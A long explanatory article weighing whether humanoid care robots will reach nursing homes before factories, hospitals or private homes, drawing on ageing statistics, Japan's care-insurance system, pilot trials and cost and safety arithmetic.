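# Will humanoid care robots arrive first in nursing homes?

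## Ageing, nursing homes and humanoid robots

Humanoid care robots are general-purpose machines with a head, a torso and two arms, designed to work with older people who can no longer manage alone. Robot companies and several governments propose them because the number of very old people is rising while the working-age population is shrinking in the countries ageing fastest. Many of these companies and governments expect the robots to do regular work in nursing homes first. Others expect factories, hospitals or private homes to come first, or think nursing homes will keep buying simpler machines. Some of this disagreement arises because people use "nursing home", "robot" and "first" in different senses.

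### How old the populations are

The Japanese government estimated that 36.24 million people in Japan were aged 65 or over in September 2026, a record share of the population (Xinhua, *Proportion of people aged 65 or older in Japan hits record high*, 2026). South Korea, which officially counted 11.12 million, has a younger population that is ageing faster (The Korea Times, *1 in 5 South Koreans aged 65 and older in 2026*, 2026). Its statistics ministry expects people aged 65 or over to make up more than 40 percent of the population by 2050 (Kim, *11.12 Million People Aged 65 and Over*, 2026), a higher share than Japan's projections show (Statistics Bureau of Japan, *The State of Older People*, 2026).

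According to official figures summarised in Hu and Lu's *The Later Life of 323 Million People* (2026), China has 223.65 million older people, far more than any of the other countries, but they are still a smaller part of its population. The 323 million are people aged 60 or over, a threshold that Chinese officials often use and that makes the country look older in headlines. The American figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026), and the German share comes from the bureau's report, as cited in Fortune (2026). The projections below for Germany and China are United Nations estimates of how many older people there will be, not their share of the population. They come from *Older population, 65 years old or over* (2026), a table by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute.

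| Country | Share aged 65 or over | Projection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 29.6% (September 2026) | 34.8% in 2040, 37.1% in 2050 | Xinhua; Statistics Bureau |
| Germany | about 25% (2025) | 23.7 million people in 2050, up from 19.3 million in 2023 | Fortune; JILPT |
| South Korea | 21.6% (2026) | 34.3% in 2040, 40.1% in 2050 | The Korea Times; Kim |
| United States | 18.9% (2025) | 23.4% in 2060 | U.S. Census Bureau |
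| China | 15.9% (end of 2025) | 390 million people in 2050, up from 204 million in 2023 | Hu and Lu; JILPT |

The share of people over 65 is only a rough guide to the need for care, because most people in their late sixties look after themselves. In Japan, about 36 percent of people over 65 are 80 or older. In South Korea the figure is 22.7 percent, so a large part of its demand for care is still to come. The United States is ageing too, but slowly enough that the Census Bureau expects it to drop from the 48th-oldest country to the 110th by 2060.

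Care also depends on how many younger people there are to provide it. Japan had two people of working age for every person over 65 in 2025 and will have 1.3 in 2070, according to the Cabinet Office's *The State of Ageing* (2026). This decline underlies the official estimate that Japan will need 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022.

### Where older people get care

Unpaid help from family and friends remains the main source of long-term care for older people worldwide, according to the Census Bureau. Institutional care can be a small part of the total, as in China, where registered care homes have 4.98 million beds, a little over two for every hundred people aged 65 or over. Beds in neighbourhood facilities bring the total to about three and a half per hundred, though not everyone that age needs one. Chinese policy now also treats the home as a place for professional care.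 By the end of 2025 the country had set up 495,000 "family care beds", places in people's own homes to which care services come, according to Zhu's *New Steps for China's Elder-Care Industry*.

Paid care comes in several settings. In home visits, a care worker, nurse or therapist comes to the person's home to help with a particular task, such as a wash or a meal, and then leaves. Japan also has crews who bring a bathtub with them. In day care, the older person spends the day at a centre, with meals, exercise and perhaps a bath, and sleeps at home. Assisted living is an American term for housing where residents have their own room or flat and buy meals, cleaning and some personal help. Staff are on site, but residents manage much of the day themselves.

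Nursing homes take people for whom assisted living is no longer enough. Staff are responsible for residents at every hour, including those who cannot turn over in bed without help. A robot that is suitable for assisted living, where residents can step aside or tell it to stop, may be unsuitable for a nursing home, where many residents can do neither.

### Japan's care system

Much of the evidence about robots in elder care comes from Japan, which introduced long-term care insurance in 2000. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. The insurance covers people over 40. Local government assesses each applicant and assigns a level of need, from level 1, at which a person can mostly eat and use the bathroom alone, to level 5, at which the person can do neither and often has marked difficulty understanding. The state sets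 a single price for each service across all homes. A home cannot charge more for being better, so it competes for residents through location, convenience and reputation. Homes must also meet a legal staffing ratio.

The core of the system is two kinds of home, both non-profit by law. The *tokuyo*, or special nursing home, helps residents with eating, toileting and washing, and most stay until they die. The *roken* is a rehabilitation facility whose residents often come straight from hospital and stay three to six months, with the aim of going home. Average occupancy is about 97 percent in the *tokuyo* and 90 percent in the *roken*.

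There are also private fee-paying homes, which companies may run and where residents pay for their own housing. Those that provide care under the insurance are classed as "specified facilities", a category that also includes some other kinds of housing. In *Research Project on Better Care Workplaces through Higher Productivity* (2026), Japan's health ministry counted the services that billed the insurance between April and September 2025. They included 8,572 *tokuyo* and another 2,571 small neighbourhood ones, 4,132 *roken*, 6,090 specified facilities and 14,314 small group homes for people with dementia. A press report about "a Japanese nursing home" could mean any of them. The difference matters for robots, because a company that sets its own housing charges can use them to pass on the cost of a machine, an option a *tokuyo* lacks.

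### A care worker's day

The work in a nursing home falls into direct care, peripheral tasks and company.

Direct care is work on or with the resident's body. In the morning, staff wake residents, change them, wash and dress them, and move them from bed to wheelchair. This last step, called a transfer, is among the heaviest parts of the job, and staff repeat it all day as residents go to the toilet, the table, the bath and back to bed. At meals, staff feed those who cannot feed themselves and watch for choking. Between meals, they bathe residents and help them use the toilet. Eggleston and colleagues expected physically straining tasks such as lifting to be among the first that homes would automate, because these tasks wear out staff.

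Peripheral tasks are those done around the resident, such as making beds, collecting laundry, wiping tables, fetching towels and pads, handing out tea and returning the trolley. At night, a small shift walks the corridors and checks on sleeping residents. Peripheral tasks also include paperwork. Staff record what each resident ate, drank and excreted, and pass the information to the next shift. The health ministry uses similar categories when it measures how new equipment affects working time. Its slides *Trends in Care Technology Policy* (2026) separate direct care from rounds and walking, and both from records and coordination.

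Company means conversation, singing, games, a walk in the garden, or sitting with someone who is frightened. Homes schedule some of this as activities, but much of the rest happens during direct care, when a worker chats to a resident while buttoning a shirt or holding a spoon. A machine that took over feeding would therefore also remove a chance to talk, unless the home had the worker spend the freed time with the resident in some other way.

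Peripheral tasks, such as carrying towels, are the easiest to do away from people in the home. A robot's mistakes in these tasks are less likely to cause serious injuries, such as the broken hip a resident could suffer if a robot dropped them.

### What counts as a robot

Japan's economy ministry defines a robot as something that senses information, makes a decision based on it and takes a physical action in response. The health ministry adds that a care robot either helps care workers directly or helps a frail person become more independent. Eggleston and colleagues list ten official types from 2017, including transfer aids, walking aids, toileting aids, devices for communication or dementia therapy, and monitoring systems. A typical monitoring system is a sensor in or under the mattress that detects whether the sleeper is restless or has left the bed, and alerts a carer's phone or a screen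 in the staff room. Such a sensor fits the economy ministry's definition only if sending an alert counts as a physical action.

Since then the official category has widened further. The health ministry now uses the term "care technology" and lists sixteen priority types of equipment, none of them humanoid. They include a powered suit that helps the carer with lifting, a toilet that staff can move within the room, a device that predicts when a resident will need the toilet, and software for keeping care records.

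Headlines about robots in Japanese nursing homes often refer to bed sensors. In the health ministry's survey of autumn 2025, 47.2 percent of residential and overnight services had monitoring equipment, while 15.8 percent had transfer aids and 2.9 percent had communication devices. Eggleston and colleagues also counted transfer aids, mobility aids and monitoring or communication devices as robots. They found that homes that adopted robots had less difficulty keeping staff, but their data are from 2017.

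Loose usage also occurs outside Japan. In *"Cyber Caregivers" Enter Elder Care* (2026), People's Daily Online used "cyber caregivers" for three Chinese products: a walking-assist exoskeleton two centimetres thick that fits under ordinary clothes, a vest whose airbags inflate within 0.15 seconds when the wearer starts to fall, and a toilet that drives to the user's side at the press of a button. All three could be valuable to an older person, but none has arms or could do a second job.

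Hoists, bathing machines and bed sensors are single-purpose devices. Makers of humanoids give them arms and hands so that one machine can, in principle, do many jobs in rooms designed for people, using the door handles, cupboards and trolleys already there. Humanoids may have wheels or legs. A wheeled base stays upright when the motors stop and suits the level floors and lifts of a modern care home. Legs can manage steps, but a two-legged robot has to balance all the time and may fall if its power fails, which could seriously injure a nearby person with brittle bones.

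Social robots are built to talk, entertain or comfort, and can handle objects or people barely, if at all. Some look like animals, such as Paro, a furry robotic seal. Others look like people and are easily confused with humanoids. Pepper, a robot from the Japanese company SoftBank, has a head, a torso, two arms and a wheeled base, but it uses its hands to gesture and cannot do useful lifting with them. For care work it is therefore a social robot, and a photograph of it leading a gymnastics class is not evidence that robots can do physical tasks such as making a bed.

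### What "arriving first" means

A robot can arrive in a workplace in a weak sense or a strong one, and it helps to separate three stages.

In a pilot, a nursing home tries the robot for a limited time. The maker often lends the robot and may send an engineer to stand beside it, so the home risks little and makes no commitment. A pilot is evidence that a manager was willing to allow the robot into the home.

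Paid deployment begins when the home's operator buys or rents the robot. This is better evidence that the robot is worth having, though subsidies weaken that evidence. One Japanese scheme, in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, covers four-fifths of the cost of care technology, so a manager may buy a machine they would not have bought at full price.

Routine use means that the robot works every day and that staff plan their shifts around it. A practical test is whether the manager has to call in another person when the robot breaks down, since that shows whether it was doing part of the work or was an extra.

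Nursing homes might come first in pilots, which bring publicity and suit public research programmes, while factories come first in routine use. Reaching one stage does not guarantee reaching the next, even for equipment much simpler than a humanoid. In the Japanese health ministry's survey, 169 of the 903 care services that had acquired transfer aids no longer used them, compared with only 49 of the 2,769 that had acquired monitoring equipment.

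## The case that nursing homes come first

Wang Youhua, a gerontologist at Southwest University in China, expects nursing homes to remain "the main battlefield" for elder-care robots for another two to three years. Family homes would follow gradually, once the technology has matured and costs have dropped. Xinhua's *Nursing homes lead the way in China's robot boom* (2026) reported the forecast in April, so it runs until 2028 or 2029. Wang compares the present robots to toddlers that struggle with dialect, noise and emergencies, and Xinhua adds that the capable ones cost more than a human carer. These faults help explain the forecast, since an expensive and unreliable robot may do the most work and the least harm in a nursing home.

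Wang's forecast was about elder-care robots in general. The machines in the Xinhua article include a nursing bed that responds to speech, so the forecast could come true even if nursing homes bought no humanoid robots.

### Who holds the view

*Robots Get to Work at WAIC* (Guo and Zhou, 2026) reports that people in the Chinese industry also expect care institutions to be the main market until robots enter private homes in large numbers. The Wuhan company Guanggu Dongzhi has designed a humanoid, the Lumen S1, for nursing homes and retirement communities. Lu Kelin, who runs a Shanghai technology company, told reporters that the likely winners were firms that make their own core parts, obtain medical-device registration and can run a profitable business in institutions (Cheng, 2026, *Elder-Care Robots Should Take a Pragmatic Route*).

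Some care operators have invested in robot makers or agreed to work with them. Charm Care, a Japanese chain, is buying ¥300 million of shares in the humanoid maker donut robotics, according to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). Two care companies linked to the publisher Gakken earlier invested $2.5 million in Aeolus Robotics, whose robot carries goods and monitors residents. In South Korea, the care company Caring has signed a memorandum with a Chinese start-up to develop a humanoid, according to Asia Business Daily's *Caring Partners with Chinese Robotics Startup to Develop 'Humanoid Care Robots'*. Share purchases are weaker evidence than orders, though, because a shareholder profits if the robot sells anywhere, including to hotels.

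Eggleston and fellow economists expected large nursing homes to adopt robots before small ones, partly because large homes tend to compete well for residents and partly because they can spread a robot's cost over more people. Their prediction doesn't address whether nursing homes will adopt robots before anyone else does.

### Before private homes, or before every other workplace

"Nursing homes first" can mean that humanoids will work regularly in nursing homes before they do in private homes. It can also mean that they will work regularly in nursing homes before any other workplace, including factories and hotels. The second claim is much stronger, and few of the people above make it.

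Wang compares nursing homes only with family homes. *When Will Household Robots Come Home?* (Gong, 2026) reports that Huang Qingqiu, co-founder of the Chinese robotics company Moqi, calls the home the end point for robots, not the starting point, but would start with hotels and apartment buildings rather than nursing homes. Another Chinese maker, Zeno, is starting with hotels, laundries and elder care together. The Japanese start-up Enactic says it is "starting with care facilities", but this describes only its own plans. In slides from July 2026, donut robotics lists jobs for humanoids in manufacturing, construction and retail as well as care.

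Eggleston and colleagues hypothesise that automation will be slower in services than in manufacturing, because fewer service tasks are technically easy to automate, but that service automation will move faster in ageing societies than in young ones. If humanoids follow that pattern, they will reach factories before nursing homes, even in Japan.

The arguments that follow are therefore mostly arguments about private homes.

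### One machine for many residents, day and night

A robot costs about the same wherever it works, so the more useful hours it works, the less each one costs. A nursing home has much more work for a robot than a flat with one or two people, including some at night, when it could make rounds or move supplies. Among the non-profit homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied, *tokuyo* had an average of 62 residents and *roken* had 89.

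A robot much simpler than a humanoid can cost far less per hour of work in a nursing home than in a flat, because it is used for more of the day. Charm Care's *Trial of the PUDU CC1 Commercial Cleaning Robot* (2024) describes an 18-day test of a floor-cleaning robot on two floors of one nursing home. Staff would have spent about 90 hours a month cleaning the same floors, which at ¥1,700 an hour comes to ¥153,000. The robot cost ¥3 million and was expected to last five years, which comes to ¥50,000 a month, excluding repairs. It would run for four hours a day, so each hour of cleaning would cost a little over ¥400. If the same robot cleaned a flat for twenty minutes a day, each hour would cost ¥5,000, about three times the hourly cost of staff.

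For a humanoid, the argument holds only if there is enough work it can do and that work does not all come at once. Eggleston and colleagues give the example of monitoring equipment that covers several beds in a room. A humanoid has one pair of hands, so residents must take turns using it, and nearly everyone needs help at the same time before breakfast. The robot would have to justify its cost in the quieter hours, with jobs such as laundry and restocking.

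The size of the home also matters. According to figures Cheng quotes, China had 395,000 care institutions and neighbourhood facilities at the end of 2025, with 7.68 million beds. That is an average of about 19 beds each, too few in many places to keep a robot busy.

The best test of this argument would be logs of how many hours a day the robots work. If humanoids in large homes were active for only three or four hours a day, like the cleaning robot, sharing them would have lowered their cost far less than advocates expect. The argument would also be weaker if small homes adopted humanoids as readily as large ones. Larger homes have so far been more likely to adopt care robots, but those robots were mostly sensors and lifting aids.

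### Rooms that resemble one another

Robots do worse in unfamiliar places. Gu Jie, the founder of the Shanghai humanoid maker Fourier, told Guo and Zhou that robots are not yet in private homes because the standard of safety certification is very high and because their software does not yet let them reliably enter an unfamiliar room and do something as simple as handing over a glass of water. In September 2026 the American company Figure AI published results from 30 homes that its robot had never trained in. According to Gong, the robot completed about 56 percent of its tasks, which included folding towels and making beds.

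A robot in a nursing home has to learn far fewer places than one built to work in any private home. The bedrooms follow one or two plans, and lifts connect level corridors. Engineers can map the building once and correct mistakes where they happen. The manager can also change the building to suit the robot, for instance by keeping towels on the same shelf on every floor, which few families would tolerate for long. Families may also not want the robot's cameras in their homes. *A Little More Patience for Robots Entering the Home* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) points out that privacy makes it hard to collect as much training data in households as in factories.

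Xinhua describes one such correction, from trials at a nursing home in Qingdao. A resident told a speech-controlled bed, in thick dialect, "I want to lean back for a bit." The bed did nothing because it recognised only standard commands such as "raise the headrest". Technicians recorded the phrase, and the manufacturer rebuilt the bed's language software with the help of an AI company.

Residents may be a bigger difficulty for robots than unfamiliar rooms, which the argument so far treats as the main one. Their bodies and abilities differ, and Wang Yan (2026) adds in *A Shortfall of 5.5 Million Carers* that beds and bathrooms in Chinese nursing homes are far from standard too. Guangming Daily's *From Usable to Useful* (2026) reports that some companion robots recognise 95 percent of what people say in the laboratory but less than 60 percent in a nursing home, with its noise, dialects and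 slurred voices. In a home in Xi'an, a meal-delivery robot stopped at the wrong resident's door several times, although corridors of similar rooms should have suited it.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a humanoid that works well in one nursing home succeeds more often, without retraining, in a second nursing home than in unfamiliar private homes. That comparison would settle the matter. If the two success rates were close, this argument would be much weaker.

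### Staff who can step in

When a robot fails, someone has to notice, make it safe and finish the job. Guangming Daily describes how a man in Chongqing who lived alone with a companion robot slipped in his bathroom one night. The robot detected a problem and alerted his son, who was in another city and could do nothing. A social worker from the station downstairs arrived ten minutes later and took him to hospital. A nursing home has a carer on the same corridor, who also knows which residents can wait while someone deals with a stalled robot.

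Helping the robot has to take less time than the robot saves. Suppose a robot saves a carer five minutes each time it succeeds, and it succeeds 56 percent of the time, as Figure's did in unfamiliar homes. It then saves an average of 2.8 minutes per attempt, before counting the time lost to failures. But it fails in 44 percent of attempts, so the gain disappears if each failure takes more than about six minutes of the carer's time on top of doing the job by hand. Retrieving a robot from another floor could easily take that long. At a 95 percent success rate, each failure could take up an hour and a half before the robot lost the carer time overall.

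The argument that staff are nearby to help a robot is also in tension with the one that it can work day and night, because the fewest staff are around at night, when the corridors are empty. Guangming Daily reports that one home installed radar to detect falls. False alarms sent night staff running to sleeping residents more than ten times in one shift, and eventually someone unplugged the radar. If carers also start switching humanoids off at night, having staff nearby will be less of an advantage than it seems.

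### One buyer who can sign, claim and insure

To reach a thousand families, a robot maker has to make a thousand sales and send engineers to a thousand addresses. A single nursing-home operator can buy robots for many sites. Charm Care's group, for example, has 91 homes. Makers can also reach homes through their existing suppliers. SK Intellix, a South Korean company, wants to place a wellness robot (not a humanoid) in nursing homes. *SK Intellix Moves to Bring Its AI Robot into Care Facilities* (Hwang, 2026) reports that one of the company's partners makes care-management software that about 14,000 institutions use, and will help find homes for the trials.

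Care facilities can also claim subsidies that households cannot. In fiscal 2025, Tokyo Metropolitan Government offered them half the cost of a cleaning or meal-delivery robot, on spending of up to ¥2.4 million each, provided they tested its effects for at least a month. For fiscal 2026, its scheme for digital technology and task sharing in care offers 50 facilities three-quarters of the cost of "avatar" and similar robots that take over some of the conversation with residents.

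Liability is another reason nursing homes may come first. The People's Daily commentary raises the question of who is responsible if a robot fails to report a fall or delays a call for help, and suggests that officials consider leasing, insurance and subsidised pilots. An operator that already insures itself against accidents to residents can negotiate cover for robots in all its homes at once, while a family would have to work this out alone or trust the manufacturer.

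The argument requires a buyer who can keep paying after the subsidy has covered the purchase. Li Chunhong, who runs a social-work organisation in Beijing, told Guangming Daily that upgrades and maintenance for a voice robot could cost more than the robot itself, and that a community service provider could not sustain this. Whether a humanoid would pay for itself is a separate question. But if homes let their contracts lapse when public money ran out, the convenience of having a single buyer would have led to little more than pilots.

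Makers might also find a way to reach families directly. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that a Wuhan company planned to send 100 humanoids to ordinary households from the third quarter of the year. These pilots are free, so they do not show that families would pay. If a few thousand households rented humanoids at full price, that would seriously weaken Wang's forecast.

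### Starting without touching anyone

Supporters propose that humanoids start with laundry and other peripheral tasks, where mistakes seldom injure anyone. Staff would have time to get used to the robots, and makers would have time to improve them, before the robots move on to direct care, if they ever do.

Japanese nursing homes have already separated much of the housekeeping from physical care. Japan's health ministry defines a "care assistant" as someone who sets out and clears meals, cleans, makes beds and takes out rubbish without physically assisting residents. A robot could take over part of that job without the home having to redesign everyone else's. In *A Robot That Sorts Laundry, an AI That Watches Swallowing*, Seo (2026) describes seeing a laundry robot in Japan shake out a T-shirt and spread it flat. Its developer aims to give robots the work that care staff do not have to do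 themselves.

The first step is plausible, but a humanoid would still have to do several of these tasks well enough to replace a collection of cheaper alternatives. A home can buy a floor cleaner for one job, as Charm Care's trial showed, and hire an assistant for the rest. If homes automated their floors and meal deliveries and then stopped, that would support the claim that automation starts with peripheral tasks, but it would count against humanoids.

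The later step, from handling laundry to handling people, is much more doubtful, because residents can tense up or lose their balance. Wang Yan notes that the functions easiest to automate tend not to be those where carers are scarcest, and that there are still few mature products for turning, moving and bathing residents. Practice with laundry may improve a robot's grip and navigation without bringing it much closer to lifting a person safely. A sign of progress would be a humanoid that began with laundry and later earned approval for some form of direct care.

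Some humanoids have started with tasks other than lifting or laundry. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes one that leads residents in tai chi at Shenzhen Nursing Home. Leading tai chi avoids the danger of lifting, but the staff still have to do the laundry.

### What the stronger claim would need

Other workplaces offer most of these advantages, often in a better form. A factory on three shifts can keep a robot busy all night with technicians close by. Hotel rooms are more alike than nursing home bedrooms, and most guests can get out of the robot's way. Large hotel chains can also sign contracts for many sites, and they have at least as much laundry.

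The case for putting nursing homes ahead of all these places depends on an advantage that the others lack. One possible advantage is subsidies, since hotels cannot claim Tokyo's money for care facilities. The Chinese government's plan of November 2026 also backs service robots in care institutions and communities, though Cheng stresses that it does not name humanoids or any other form. Another possible advantage is tolerance for slow work. A slow robot can hold up an assembly line, but a nursing home can usually wait ten more minutes for clean towels. This distinguishes nursing homes from factories but hardly from hotels, where housekeeping can often wait as well.

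The remaining possible reason is the need for staff. If nursing homes are so short-staffed that they will accept a robot a hotel or factory would send back, they could come first even though they are harder places for a robot to work. If hotels or factories used humanoids routinely while nursing homes were still running pilots, that would refute the stronger claim that nursing homes come before hotels and factories, but it would not affect Wang's claim.

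## The case for other workplaces, private homes or simpler machines

Humanoids already work at Toyota and at Schaeffler, a German supplier of bearings and car parts, according to *The Realistic Pathway to Home* by Agility Robotics, the American company that makes the humanoid Digit. Other companies are selling humanoids to households, and some roboticists doubt that the human shape is worth having at all. These people mostly have warehouses or dishwashers in mind, not elder care, so their reasons need some adjustment before they apply to nursing homes.

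### Factories and warehouses first

Agility compares factories with private homes and does not discuss nursing homes. It starts by noting that developers trained language models on text that was already online, but no similar store of data exists on how a body moves, with the forces, joint limits and contacts involved. Robot companies have to produce that data themselves through demonstrations, simulation and real use. A robot that moves crates between the same two points needs relatively little of it. A household robot needs new data for every kind of task, in rooms that can change from one minute to the next. A nursing home is somewhere between the two, with fixed corridors but residents who change from day to day.

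Safety is the more serious obstacle. Agility admits that its robots still fall. In a factory, they can fall inside a work cell, where barriers separate them from human workers. For homes, the company considers a robot that works only 95 percent of the time unacceptable and wants outside organizations to check the calculated risk of injury.

A robot with a 95 percent success rate could save carers a lot of time and still be too unreliable for a nursing home. Suppose it attempts 20 tasks a day and fails at one, and one in every thousand failures injures somebody. A home with one robot would then have an injury about every three years. If Charm Care's group had one in each of its 91 homes, there would be an injury somewhere in the group about every eleven days.

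A nursing home could create its own work cell by keeping the robot in the laundry room with the door shut. But commercial laundries have much more of the same work and no residents nearby, so they would have more reason to buy the robot.

Agility is working towards a humanoid that can safely leave the work cell, and it helped to write a forthcoming international standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to keep their balance. Such standards would let an insurer check whether a new robot complies. But this one is for industry, and it is hard to see how meeting it would show that a robot is safe among people who cannot step out of its way.

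Agility thinks families will pay no more for a humanoid than for a car, while capable humanoids cost far more than that to make. It therefore sells first to manufacturing and logistics, which it says have millions of unfilled jobs, and expects larger production runs to bring the cost down. In Koetsier's *Robots won't do chores, with OpenMind CEO Jan Liphardt*, Liphardt, who runs the robotics company OpenMind, suggests choosing tasks for robots by ranking them by what people now pay a human to do them. Loading a dishwasher and folding laundry come near the bottom. This ranking also counts against the plan to start humanoids on peripheral tasks in nursing homes, because those are much the same chores at similarly low wages.

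Humanoids' progress in industry is harder to establish than the list of customers suggests. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* reports that Figure AI's robots work on assembly lines, and that the Walker S2, from the Chinese company UBTECH, carries loads on production lines and changes its own battery. People use humanoids from Unitree, another Chinese maker, mostly for research and demonstrations. Some newer industrial humanoids are still in pilots. In November 2026 the Lausanne start-up Embodied AI had its humanoid, AIR, on trial at several manufacturers, according to ICTjournal's *An EPFL Spin-off Unveils a Humanoid Robot That Learns on the Job* (2026). AIR learns tasks from human demonstrations, and its makers want it to work alongside factory staff.

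Agility does not say how many robots Toyota and Schaeffler have, or on what terms. A plant would count as a customer whether it had two Digits in a fenced corner or two hundred. Scientific American also points out that engineers give robots in factories, warehouses and hospitals one job to do very well. A humanoid that only moves crates is, in practice, a single-purpose machine, and it could be in routine use for years without showing that it can do the ten different jobs that would justify buying it for a nursing home.

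### Hospitals as an early customer

Hospitals lack the factory's main advantage because they are full of sick people, but they have a steady flow of samples, medicines, meals and linen to move. They employ nurses, whose time costs more than a cleaner's, so by Liphardt's rule hospitals have more to gain from a robot that takes over errands.

Trials of humanoids in Japanese hospitals have been short or small. In March 2026 the Tokyo company ZEALS spent three days testing a legged humanoid, the Unitree G1, at the University of Tsukuba Hospital. ZEALS (2026) describes tests of walking, avoiding obstacles, guiding people by voice and making deliveries. By August the company was testing its own wheeled humanoid, the D1, in Nagoya. A photograph in Udinmwen's *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026) shows it carrying dishes on a tray at Juko Osu Hospital.

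The D1 is 129 centimetres tall, costs ¥5 million and can lift up to 5 kilograms with each arm, according to PCWPlus's *Japan Would Put 10 Million AI-Driven Humanoid Robots to Work by 2040* (2026). In Nagoya it directed visitors and cleaned tables. ZEALS plans to build 100 of the robots by March 2027 and to run them for 10,000 hours in total, an average of 100 hours each, or two and a half working weeks. This is much closer to a series of pilots than to routine use.

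In September the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji published a brief, second-hand account of a test of the D1 at an elder care facility in Tokyo. The robot understood spoken commands and delivered objects, but its arm shook when it lifted a glass jug, and it repeatedly failed to pour. ZEALS seems to be testing the robot wherever it can find a willing host, so the order of its pilots is weak evidence about which kind of workplace will buy it.

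Insurance for the D1 also weakens one argument for nursing homes. PCWPlus reports that the insurer Mitsui Sumitomo already offers cover for the robot's users, because it could injure someone, damage property or leak personal data. If any employer can buy a ready-made policy, a large care operator gains less from being able to negotiate its own.

A longer trial is under way in Taiwan. Kawasaki Robotics' *Kawasaki Develops Nurse Assistant Robot with Foxconn* (2025) announced that the two companies had been testing a robot called Nurabot at Taichung Veterans General Hospital since April 2025 and hoped to start selling it in fiscal 2026. Nurabot has wheels, two gripping arms and a cargo compartment. Kawasaki Heavy Industries lists its main jobs as carrying blood samples and medicines, showing new patients around and teaching them about hygiene. Kawasaki says it started in Taiwan because of the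 severe shortage of nurses there, the same reason others give for starting in nursing homes.

None of these jobs involves lifting a patient. *Humanoid robots in the operating room* (2026) proposes bringing humanoids into surgery in stages, and it too starts with supplies, equipment and preparing the room between operations. If hospitals come first, nursing homes may follow soon after, because much of the carrying is the same.

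### Private homes first

One argument for private homes is that so many older people live in them. China's care homes and neighbourhood facilities have so few beds that at least 96% of people aged 65 or over must live elsewhere. Many older people want to stay in their own homes. Richard van Hooijdonk, a Dutch futurist, uses ageing at home as part of his argument for household humanoids.

Households can already order a humanoid robot called Neo from the Norwegian-American company 1X, which announced it in 2025 as the first humanoid ready for consumers. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, gives its price as US$20,000, its height as 168 centimetres and its weight as 30 kilograms. 1X promises that Neo will do chores such as folding laundry and loading the dishwasher. In April 2026, the company started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, that can make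 up to 10,000 robots a year, and longform.social reports a goal of 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. These figures describe capacity and goals, so they do not show how many robots have reached customers or how many customers still use them after a month.

A household can also hire a robot. In August 2026 Live Science's *Have your say* reported that Tau Robotics was hiring out cleaning robots to people in San Francisco for about $30 an hour. At that rate, Neo's purchase price would pay for about 670 hours of cleaning, which is more than six years at two hours a week. Many households would therefore do better to hire.

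One of the main arguments for nursing homes is that a single robot can serve many residents. A hired robot can also serve many flats, if someone takes it from one to the next. This arrangement suits weekly cleaning, but it would be little use to a person who needs help getting to the toilet at three in the morning.

For difficult tasks, Sandoval explains, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls Neo remotely. The employee can see whatever the robot sees in the house, and 1X records the session to train the robot. If an operator spends an hour on an hour's worth of chores, the robot saves no labour, although remote work could attract people who live far away or cannot do heavy jobs. Unless each operator can look after several robots, customers are paying mainly for a person's remote work. An older person who needs washing or dressing may also object more than a healthy buyer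 would to an unseen stranger operating the robot.

Estimates of what humanoids can do in homes have changed fast. In *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, Ticong (2026) took the failure rate from Stanford University's AI Index in April. Figure's 56 percent success rate in unfamiliar homes came five months later. The tests differed, so the two results do not measure progress exactly, but the older one is now a poor guide to what the best robots can do.

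Experts also disagree about how soon robots will enter homes. A roboticist told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but shortened his estimate after seeing a robot spread peanut butter. It judged how hard it was pressing from the way the knife bent and crushed the bread, and this worked much better than he expected. But Sandoval cites a robotics federation's view that it may be 20 years before people accept androids in their homes.

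Even if humanoids reach private homes first, humanoid care robots may not. Most people who spend $20,000 on a new kind of appliance probably do not need help to eat or wash. A robot that empties the dishwasher for a healthy couple is a household appliance, but the same robot would be doing care work in the flat of a frail 85-year-old widow, with nobody there to help if it fell on her. Sales figures will be of little use for assessing elder care unless they separate these two kinds of customer.

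### Simpler machines instead

Aaron Edsinger, a former director of robotics at Google, runs Hello Robot, a Californian company that makes a wheeled robot called Stretch. He told O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, that a robot that looks humanoid sets expectations so high that it will struggle to meet them. People expect a machine with a face and hands to do what a person can do. They don't expect conversation or good judgement from Stretch, which some have compared to a coat rack.

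The latest model, Stretch 4, came out in May 2026. It has a telescoping gripper that can fetch a bottle of water and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. O'Brien visited Brenda and Brian Marquis, a couple in New Hampshire who could not find enough home care staff and were trying out a Stretch through a university laboratory. Brian has dementia and a brain injury, and several times a day the robot reminds him to eat, drink, exercise or take his medicine. When he goes into the bathroom, it prompts him to wash. Brenda said it saved her hours of work a day and that she could now leave Brian with it while she went shopping.

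This is one couple's account of a research project, but it describes a robot helping a frail man every day. Much of the help comes from reminders and exercise videos, which do not need an arm. A screen and a few sensors might provide some of it, though a screen fixed to the wall could not move to wherever he is.

Stretch is simple, but it costs nearly $30,000, about 50% more than Neo. Edsinger therefore has to argue for it on safety and reliability, at least until Hello Robot makes enough robots to lower the price.

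The case is strong on safety. O'Brien reports that humanoids are still far from useful in most homes and could trip and hurt people with limited mobility. The roboticist who spoke to Scientific American said two-legged robots are also dangerous because they have to throw a leg forward very fast when they start to fall. He prefers what he calls "centaur robots", which have a wheeled base, arms and a head.

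That description also fits the D1, so the safety objection applies mostly to legs. Edsinger objects to the human appearance and would presumably have the same doubts about a humanoid on wheels.

Aude Billard, who heads a robot-learning laboratory at EPFL in Lausanne, argued in *Science* (2024) that artificial intelligence, data and control theory are not enough without a body, and especially hands, suited to the task. Some tasks, such as steadying a package as it slips, require a response within milliseconds. Billard (2025) added that robots working around people need an accurate sense of touch and of their own position, and compared this with finding a light switch without bumping into things. A carer relies on the same senses when pulling a sleeve over a stiff arm. If Billard is right, a humanoid with excellent software but crude hands would be limited to carrying things, which a cart can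 also do.

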